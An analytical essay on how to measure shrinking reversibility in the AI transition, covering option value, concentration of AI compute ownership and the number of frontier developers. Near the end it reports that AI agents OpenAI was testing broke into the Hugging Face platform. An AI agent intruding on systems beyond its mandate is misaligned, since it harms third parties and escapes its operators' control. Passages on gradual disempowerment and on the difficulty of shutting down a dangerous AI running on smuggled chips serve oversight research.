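# Indicators that reversibility is shrinking during the AI transition

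## What does it mean for reversibility to shrink, and what must an indicator of it do?

Artificial intelligence is taking over work that people used to do in companies, public offices and politics. Many of the resulting arrangements are easy to undo. For example, a firm that dislikes its new AI system can cancel the subscription. Others may become so slow or expensive to undo that nobody tries, and a few may become permanent. Reversibility is how feasible it is to undo an arrangement. Nobody can observe it directly without trying to undo the arrangement, so anyone who wants to know whether it is shrinking has to rely on indicators, which are quantities that can be measured repeatedly and should change as reversibility does.

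### What counts as reversible

Suppose a city hands its housing-benefit claims to an AI system. In the first year, the old caseworkers still work in the same building, the contract runs for twelve months, and the council could go back with one vote and a few weeks of disruption. Five years later, the caseworkers have retired or moved away, the files exist only in the supplier's format, and the tax office and two hospitals have built their own systems on top of the AI system. Going back would now take years, a hiring campaign, and the agreement of the supplier, the tax office and both hospitals. The AI system may work exactly as it did on the first day, but undoing the arrangement now costs more, takes longer and requires the consent of more actors.

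The money, agreement and time needed to reverse something can vary independently. Amending a constitution costs little but requires many people to consent, while replacing a power station may need only its owner's decision and still take a decade. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others go away only if somebody works to undo them. Publishing the parameters of an AI model, which makes it an open-weight model, is nearly irreversible. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, and nobody can recall every copy, however much they spend or however many people agree.

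A stable arrangement can still be reversible. It can last a century because people like it, even though a simple majority could abolish it at any time. Path dependence, which means that where a society ends up depends on earlier events, often accidents, doesn't rule out reversal either. Which side of the road a country drives on is path-dependent, yet Sweden switched from left to right in 1967.

Lock-in is a state in which the people who live under an arrangement can no longer undo it, or could do so only with prohibitive effort or loss. Other writers define it differently. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, uses the word for a feature of the world that stays stable for centuries or longer, and concedes that even a precise definition is extremely hard to put into practice. An indicator that needed centuries of data would be useless.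 In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This definition also covers a society that keeps changing but only within a narrow range, such as an endless cycle of boom and bust. But it is hard to turn into a measurement because it depends on a forecast of the far future.

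MacAskill also objects to defining lock-in by the impossibility of escape, because a ruling group might be able to change course but never want to. He regards such cases as central. The words "the people who live under an arrangement" cover them, since a dictator's freedom to repeal his own decrees does not make those decrees reversible for anyone else.

### What the ability to undo is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping options open, with wild land in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied decisions that combine an irreversible step, an uncertain payoff and a chance to learn more by waiting. Clearing a forest is the standard case. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives a hypothetical example. Preserving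 the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something precious, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who must commit to permanent preservation today gets 320 or 60, while one who can wait gets 320 or 140, because they can still turn the forest into farmland if it holds nothing precious. At even odds, committing is worth 190 and waiting is worth 230.

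In general, the gain is E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]), where D and P are the later payoffs from developing and from preserving, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The formula measures how much higher the average payoff is when the choice is made after the facts are known than when it is made beforehand using only averages. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this difference is never negative and does not depend on anyone disliking risk.

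The same arithmetic applies to an AI deployment that people may want to withdraw. Suppose the deployment gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4. If it is permanent, it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If its operators can undo it once they learn that it has gone badly, and doing so leaves them with a net loss of 10 instead of 100, the deployment is worth 60 − 4 = 56, so the ability to undo it is worth 36. If undoing it leaves a net loss of 50, the deployment is worth 60 − 20 = 40, and the ability to undo it is worth 20. Once the net loss reaches 100, that ability is worth nothing.

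It also changes which gambles make sense. A permanent deployment with these payoffs needs better than even odds, but one that can be undone at a net loss of 10 is worth trying if its chance of success is above one in eleven. Suppose a government accepts a deployment with only a 0.3 chance of success because backing out would mean a net loss of just 10. The expected value is 30 − 7 = 23. If the loss from backing out rises to 50 before the results are in, the expected value falls to 30 − 35 = −5. Shrinking reversibility has then turned a good bet into a bad one without anybody making a new decision, and nobody will have noticed unless somebody was tracking the loss from backing out.

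Keeping options open helps only if people can learn. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can never be resolved, and by the same logic, the ability to undo a decision is worthless to people who cannot tell that things have gone wrong. Waiting can also mean losing benefits and missing opportunities. With climate change, both choices have irreversible effects, since money spent on controls cannot be recovered and the damage from doing without them cannot be undone. People also sometimes want commitments that are hard to undo. MacAskill suggests that countries might welcome treaties enforced by AI if these spared them a war. A fall in reversibility is therefore a loss of options, which may or may not be worth the benefits it brings.

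### Why AI might make arrangements permanent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well in part because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People controlled these systems openly through voting and consumer choice, but the systems' dependence on human participation also gave people influence that nobody had to design. If AI does the labour and the thinking, that dependence disappears, and voting and consumer choice may weaken too. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. The process is hard to reverse because the people who would want to reverse it lose their leverage along the way.

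MacAskill adds a reason why those at the top might stay there. Rulers have always died, and none could fix their successors' values or build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims afterwards. An AI system trained to enforce a constitution could pursue those aims more reliably. Its owners could store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it.

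Sceptics reply that steam power and electricity also looked irreversible. In a narrow sense they were, since the technologies remained in use, but societies adapted to them. Legislatures, for example, kept factories but abolished the fourteen-hour workday. Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's reading, they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, when history would lead one to expect conflict, countermovements, and trends that branch or reverse.

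Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that technology has so far improved human welfare. They reply that earlier machines left people necessary, and that sufficiently capable AI might not. This difference seems crucial, because the workers who won shorter hours could stop the machines by walking out. The resistance that Jedlička expects depends on the same leverage, which AI might remove. Past absorption of technologies that still needed a workforce is weak evidence about one that does not. Jedlička is probably right, though, that the path will be bumpier than the scenarios suggest, and that people will use their leverage while they have it. An indicator should therefore be able to show a recovery, which a running total of AI systems ever deployed cannot do because it only goes up.

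### Four tests for an indicator

A useful indicator must track reversibility, not just the use of AI. It must also be possible to collect reliably, move early enough for a response to work, and be hard to manipulate.

Most of the obvious candidates do not track reversibility. The share of firms that use AI, or the share of code that AI writes, is easy to find and plot. But the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that such figures do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, the adoption rate is 100 per cent whether programmers can still read, reject and rewrite that code or no longer understand it, and many people would see the figure as good news.

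The post suggests adding other kinds of evidence, such as interviews, people's own reports of how much control they have, and checks on whether they can predict what the system will do. Its most concrete idea is to test for rubber-stamping by sending the human overseer some decisions that ought to be flagged and counting how many get through. A commenter replies that this will mostly catch the failures that testers expect. It would miss an official who spots the mistake but keeps quiet for fear of liability. Even a perfect score would show only that someone is paying attention, and reversibility also requires that this person could stop the system and that the work could go on without it. An adoption figure is therefore relevant to reversibility only when we also know whether the work could go on without AI. A firm that uses AI for nine tasks in ten but could do without it by next month is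 in a better position than a payment network that uses it for one task but could not do without it.

Even in careful work, a gap remains between a measure and its target. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and uses the loss of diversity in a group's ideas as its observable sign. In records of real chatbot conversations, the study found sudden and lasting drops in the conceptual diversity of users' messages after new GPT versions were released, though in some cases diversity rose. The drops fit the hypothesis that chatbots feed users' beliefs back to them, but they do not show that users could no longer change their minds, which is what matters for reversibility.

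Reliable collection means that different people measuring the same thing would get about the same number, this year and next. A measure's level and its trend can differ in reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A rule can therefore rely fairly safely on the doubling time, but not on models reaching a horizon of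 exactly 40 hours.

That doubling time also shows why an indicator has to move early. An indicator's lead time is the interval between its warning and the last moment at which a response would still work, and slow publication can use up all of it. An index that covers a calendar year and comes out the following April would report an event from the start of January 15 months after it happened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, 15 months is 4.2 doublings, or growth of about 18-fold. If the best models could manage one-hour tasks at the time of the event, they would manage 18-hour tasks when the index came out. If a legislature then took six months to respond, the factor would be about 57. A quarterly index published a month after the quarter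 ends would report the same event after four months, when the horizon had little more than doubled.

The speed of AI progress matters, even though an 18-fold increase in task length does not mean 18 times less reversibility and institutions change more slowly than software. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that accelerates research to compress a century of technological progress into a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions following in quick succession. A yearly index would then cover several of these decisions at once, after they had been made.

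Publishing an indicator faster does not help if the quantity it measures changes late. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, an AI adviser learns from its users while they learn from it. The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and by the weight each user gives to the AI's. Everyone eventually converges on the truth if this product is 1 or less, but the group is certain to miss it if the product is greater than 1. In simulations, a product of 0.9 led to the right answer, and 1.1 led every run to a confident false one. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on each side are enough to push the product past 1. The model is simple, since users take the AI for an independent source and nobody checks facts elsewhere, but it shows how a small change in trust can settle the outcome well before opinions visibly converge. Tracking trust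 could therefore have given a timely warning that tracking diversity of opinion would not.

Indicators are hardest to protect from manipulation where protection matters most, because the people who gain from an arrangement often hold the data on it. An agency required to report how many of its decisions a human reviews can have a clerk click "approve" ten thousand times a day. Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them is harder to game, as long as the agency doesn't know which cases contain them. Publishing an indicator can also change what it measures, even if nobody cheats. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. An official finding that an AI system can no longer be withdrawn might persuade its last critics to give up, or it might prompt them to protest in the streets.

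The tests also conflict with one another. Audited statistics are hard to fake but tend to arrive late. Signals such as job advertisements or outage reports arrive within days but are noisier, so acting on them means accepting more false alarms. Using several measures at once would help, although a cost in money, a delay in months and a count of consenting actors cannot simply be added together.

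## How concentrated is the world's AI computing power?

Compute, the computing power of the chips that train and run AI models, is the easiest of AI's main inputs to measure. Chips are physical objects that must be made, sold, shipped and installed, whereas algorithms can leak and datasets can be copied to many places. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and most of them have to report their sales to shareholders. The data centres that house the chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Buyers' spending can also become public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares, it disclosed a compute bill of $8.9 billion for half a year and $800 billion in chip contracts.

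Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns AI chips from such traces. It starts with statements by Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half among named companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spent on equipment. The method can be quite accurate when companies disclose enough. For example, CoreWeave, which rents out chips, publishes its power capacity. Epoch's estimate of its fleet implied revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

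### The effective number of owners

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all holders. It equals 1 if one holder has everything and 1/N if N holders have equal shares, so its inverse gives an effective number of equal-sized holders. Because the shares are squared, large holders account for most of the index, and a hundred tiny holders barely affect it.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million. *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (Network World, 2026) gives Epoch's totals for the other four large US owners.

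| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 0.0306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 0.0156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 0.0127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.25% | 0.0018 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 2.75% | 0.0008 |
| Everyone else | 4.35 | 21.75% | 0 to 0.009 |

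The last row needs an assumption because nobody has a full list of the smaller owners. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. Epoch thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. If no unlisted company owns more than CoreWeave, the remainder adds at most about 0.009, the same as five companies of CoreWeave's size. The HHI then lies between 0.126 and 0.136, and the effective number of owners between 7.4 and 7.9. Treating "everyone else" as a single company would wrongly reduce the effective number to 5.8.

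Epoch estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips. Counting these companies as one holder, on the theory that Beijing could direct them, and adding Epoch's highest estimate of smuggled chips (1.6 million H100-equivalents) still leaves an effective number of holders just under 7.

Ownership has become more concentrated. The five largest US owners held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. If their relative sizes had stayed the same, that rise would have taken the effective number of owners from about ten to about eight. But Epoch's ownership series stops at the end of 2025, and the stock tripled that year. If it tripled again in 2026, two-thirds of the chips now in existence are missing from the table. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that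 shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Google's entire stock of TPUs had been just under 4 million nine months earlier.

### Makers, users and countries

Chips designed by Nvidia supply over 60 per cent of total AI compute and Google's TPUs supply roughly a fifth, so the effective number of designers is 2.5 or lower. There is hardly any choice of manufacturer, because TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of the chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

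The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so use can shift without changing the ownership figures. For example, in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would not have changed an index based on ownership.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million, Anthropic's at 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs' at 1.00 million and SpaceXAI's at 0.62 million, for a total of 6.1 million. Their share of the world's computing power depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates 16 million if installation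 takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two, which puts the five developers' share at 38 or 51 per cent. Epoch's judgement that they probably used less than half therefore looks right, though the margin is not safe. Advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers, and open-weight models run by other companies probably account for much of the rest.

Nobody knows how that remainder is split among users. With 16 million chips running, and assuming no unlisted user is larger than OpenAI, the effective number of users could be anywhere from 10 to 31, which is too wide a range to track.

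Computing power is highly concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The effective number of countries is therefore just under two. The 72 per cent covers chips on US soil, whoever owns them. It is close to the 71 per cent above only by coincidence, because that figure covers chips owned by five US companies, wherever they are located.

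The figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. Some chips may also be smuggled in. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

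### How big a change has to be before it means anything

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones, because OpenAI has disclosed that its power capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) still treats that figure as uncertain. OpenAI seems to have rounded it, so the true value could be 50 megawatts higher or lower. The figure probably refers to the computing equipment alone, but Epoch allows a one-in-ten chance that it covers the whole facility, including cooling, in which case it overstates the computing equipment's power by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a further allowance for inaccuracy, the estimate is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90 per cent interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

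To convert megawatts into chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. The delay matters because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do more computing with the same electricity. By Epoch's figures, a megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to equal about 1,210 H100s. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to a quarter.

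If the errors in two such estimates were independent, the second would have to be about 1.5 times the first before one could be confident that anything had changed. OpenAI's compute grew far more than that in 2025, rising about 4.5-fold. Even at a fourfold yearly rate, growth would be detectable within three or four months. OpenAI's share of the world total, which is the figure that bears on concentration, is much harder to track. If OpenAI's compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, its share grows by a third a year, and the change would take about 16 months to exceed the error, even if the world total were known perfectly. In practice the wait would be shorter, because some errors repeat from year to year and cancel out.

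The ownership figures have a similar problem. Epoch has also published the five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. Both versions show the share rising, but their latest values differ by about four points, half the size of the reported rise. A rule that took effect at 70 per cent would have applied under one version but not the other.

Counting in H100-equivalents introduces another error, because the unit reflects only a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic, while running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as the H100-equivalent count, which rose 2.6-fold. The companies with the newest chips may therefore have a larger share of commercially important capacity than the table shows.

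### Could two developers end up with most of it?

In what Epoch calls a naïve illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. After t years their share is 0.2 × (4/3)^t, which gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five, which Epoch rounds to about 80.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on its assumptions. Epoch's range for the starting share is 15 to 20 per cent, and starting from 15 gives 63 per cent after five years. If the world total grows 3.3-fold a year, its average since 2022, the two developers reach 52 per cent. If it grows only 2.6-fold, as in Li's figures for the latest year, their calculated share would exceed 100 per cent before the end of the fourth year.

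In the original scenario, the two developers must obtain 30 per cent of all new compute in the first year, 53 per cent in the third and 95 per cent in the fifth. In the sixth year, they would need more than all of it. Long before then, they would be competing for chips with Google's search engine, Meta's advertising business and every government with AI plans. Epoch notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the two developers had absorbed the available supply, that spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling annually.

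The illustration deserves little weight as a five-year forecast, but it is more plausible for the next year or two. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's chip contracts also suggest growth. The developers' share of newly installed compute would be worth tracking because it changes before their share of the total stock, by about five months in Epoch's scenario. Chip sales data are available every quarter, but Epoch's estimates of who uses the chips are for year-ends, and that delay could cancel out the early warning.

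### Whether concentration makes things harder to undo

Concentrated ownership makes companies that rent their compute vulnerable. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used more compute than Oracle owned. If Anthropic's main hosts refused to serve it, only a handful of other companies could host it, and they would have to displace existing customers to do so. The owners could choose to cut Anthropic off, though they would lose a great deal of revenue.

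The same concentration may help a government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system, because it has fewer owners to deal with and can find large sites easily. But *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large data centres as of July 2026, some still under construction, with about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. Closing all of them would leave most of the world's AI chips running. Smuggled chips would be even harder to reach. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, examines whether regulators could verify where chips are, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is a small part of the world's stock, but it could be enough to keep a system running after everyone else had agreed to switch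 it off.

It also matters which government is acting. The United States has both the largest owners and most of the chips within its jurisdiction. A country whose hospitals run on rented American compute has neither, and concentration adds to the number of foreign actors whose consent it needs to act. Even having chips on its territory might not help much. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that neither where a company is based nor where it produces establishes government control.

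The HHI therefore does poorly on the first test for an indicator, which is whether it tracks reversibility. A rise in the HHI can make an AI system both easier for one government to shut down and harder for its users to keep. It can also help a government entrench itself by leaving it fewer companies to coerce. With eighty equal owners instead of roughly eight, no single company could do much damage by cutting off its customers, but anyone trying to withdraw a harmful model would have to persuade eighty owners.

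## How many independent developers are at the frontier?

The number of independent frontier developers depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still count, and on whether a company that relies on a rival for chips, money or training data counts as a separate developer. Owning chips is not enough to put a company at the frontier. Oracle had nearly twice as much compute as xAI at the end of 2025, but of the two, only xAI trains models that compete with the best.

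### Two, five or ten

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many AI tests into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In theory, a point represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

Here, a developer counts as within six months of the frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the world's best model did six months earlier. The table applies that rule, with three cut-offs, to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

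| Maximum lag | Score to match | Developers that qualify | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| 6 months | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | the same, plus Moonshot, Google, Alibaba | 5 |
| 12 months | 150.0 (GPT-5) | the same, plus xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai, Thinking Machines | 10 |

The count of five is sensitive to small differences in score: xAI missed it by 0.07 points. Six developers have 90 per cent intervals that include the threshold of 156.2, so the true count could be anything from two to eight. With a twelve-month cutoff instead of six, the range is nine to eleven. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6, on 5 March. Once that model was six months old, the threshold rose by more than two points, and Moonshot, Google and Alibaba all fell short. Unless one of them released a much better model that week, the higher threshold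 alone cut the six-month count from five to two in four days.

Adding up every developer's probability of qualifying would give a smoother measure, the expected number of frontier developers, in which xAI might count as half a developer. This is possible because Epoch has changed its method and can now estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both score 169. Another option is to convert months into points at the recent rate of progress, 14 points a year, and measure down from the leader's score. That gives counts of two, six and ten.

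Whichever rule is used, all the scores should come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch recalculates them as new results arrive. Astra's score, for example, was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and later rose to 169. Lee also found that the leader depends on the subject, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

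### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

The same lag in months now means a larger gap in scores. The best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and has risen by about 14 points a year since they appeared in September 2024. A developer that stayed four months behind would have gone from 2 points behind to 4.7.

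When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the leader's model could once handle tasks 1.3 times as long as the follower's could, and can now handle tasks 1.9 times as long. To stay only 2 points behind, the follower would have had to cut its lag from four months to about seven weeks.

A sudden jump by the leader has a similar effect. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, 3 points below the joint leaders. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, describe this as the closest Google had come to the lead since February. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. No model had scored above 163 by the start of September, so Google was at most about ten weeks behind in calendar time, but 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate. The gap in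 points is the better guide for a customer wondering whether Google could replace Anthropic.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag behind the best closed models of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's May analysis put the average gap at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, four months of progress would be less than 5 points, so open-weight models look closer when the gap is measured in months than in points.

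The more recent September scores put Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at 157.3. Closed models had first passed that level 4.4 months before its release. The 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3's score implies a lag of roughly three to seven months, without counting any uncertainty in the closed models' scores. By 1 September, the data still included no better open-weight model, so the central estimate of the lag had grown to almost six months.

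Kimi K3 was also the best Chinese model in those data, so the same figures describe China's lag. Epoch AI had earlier found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 onwards, with an average of seven. The 4.4-month lag at release is near the bottom of that range.

In cybersecurity, the lag seems longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on the cyber version of the index, against 171 for the leaders, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their figures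 don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

All these estimates may understate the lag. Epoch notes some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively, which would raise the models' scores more than their usefulness.

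### Is it a duopoly?

In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues described an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and attributed it to the two companies' pace of releases, one every 51 days on average (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Results from November support the label. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, came fifth with 10.9. Safety filters sometimes blocked the two leading models from attempting a task, which probably lowered their scores. The same two models also lead the ECI (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

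Epoch AI has found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The leading company changed less often than the leading model, because OpenAI often displaced its own models. Four OpenAI models in a row held the record from December 2025 to June 2026, so the company led for six months.

There is also substantial evidence that trailing developers are catching up. Kan and colleagues admit that earlier in 2026 they wrongly predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models. Under the calendar rule, Gemini 4 Argon had raised the number of developers within three months of the frontier to three by mid-November.

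Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods. They find that the time open-weight models took to match each period's first leading closed model halved from one period to the next. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning period. In the current period of AI agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

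Three periods are too few to show much of a trend, and the result depends on the tests chosen. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5, but GLM-5.2 was still a point behind GPT-5.2. A developer that matches a model from six months ago is also still behind the current leader. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their own work even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their tests. "Duopoly" fairly describes the very top in late 2026, but the two companies are only months ahead.

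### What makes a developer independent

A developer's independence depends partly on whether it could carry on if another company refused to deal with it, and on whether that company would lose money if the developer did badly. Simply counting developers doesn't measure either, as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from xAI shows. The data centre's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents equal a quarter of all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and more than half of what xAI owned.

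xAI and Anthropic are still two separate developers after the deal, but xAI now has some power to disrupt Anthropic and earns money from it. That income weakens xAI's incentive to take Anthropic's customers or publicise its failings. The chips in the deal are also unavailable to anyone who wants to switch from Anthropic to xAI.

The dependence may not last. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate in 2026, Colossus 1 would make up only about 6 per cent of it by the end of the year. xAI has also kept developing its own models, and in September it came within a fraction of a point of qualifying at six months. It therefore makes sense to keep counting the two companies separately while tracking how much of Anthropic's compute comes from competitors and how quickly Anthropic could replace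 that compute.

Some developers have closer ties. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supply it with computing power. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing backer, agreed to invest in Anthropic too. In China, Alibaba bought a large stake in Moonshot in 2024. If Google and Anthropic counted as one developer, and Alibaba and Moonshot as another, the five developers within six months of the frontier in September would become three. That count is probably too strict, since a minority investor cannot simply give orders and Google's models compete directly with Anthropic's. Every leading American developer also relies on chips from TSMC's factories, so a long stoppage there would hurt them all at once.

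Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, creates a dependence that does not appear in any contract. Cloutier and colleagues mention it as one reason leading developers cannot keep their advances secret for long. A distilled model gives users a real alternative because it keeps working if the original disappears. But a developer that relies on distillation needs the leaders to keep releasing better models. If the leaders kept their best systems in-house, several of the ten developers might fall behind together.

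Developers may also answer to the same government. Both companies within three months of the frontier in September were American, so one government could put pressure on both. The longer cut-offs add Chinese companies, which answer to a second government. Official oversight can also be uneven within one country. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently does not cover open ones.

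### Whether fewer developers is worse

If there are several developers, people harmed by one can get help from another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from a Chinese rival of OpenAI, to help defend itself. If OpenAI had been the only supplier of capable models, Hugging Face would have needed help from the company whose agents were attacking it. Rivals also have a commercial reason to expose one another's abuses, and employees who object to their company's conduct can leave for a competitor.

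The opposing argument is that every additional developer is another party that must agree to a pause. A pause lasts only until the developers outside it catch up. If developers keep progressing at about the frontier's past rate, the table's count at each cut-off is therefore the number that must agree to a pause of that length: two for three months, five for six months and ten for one year. If each would agree with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 64 per cent with two developers, 33 per cent with five and 11 per cent with ten.

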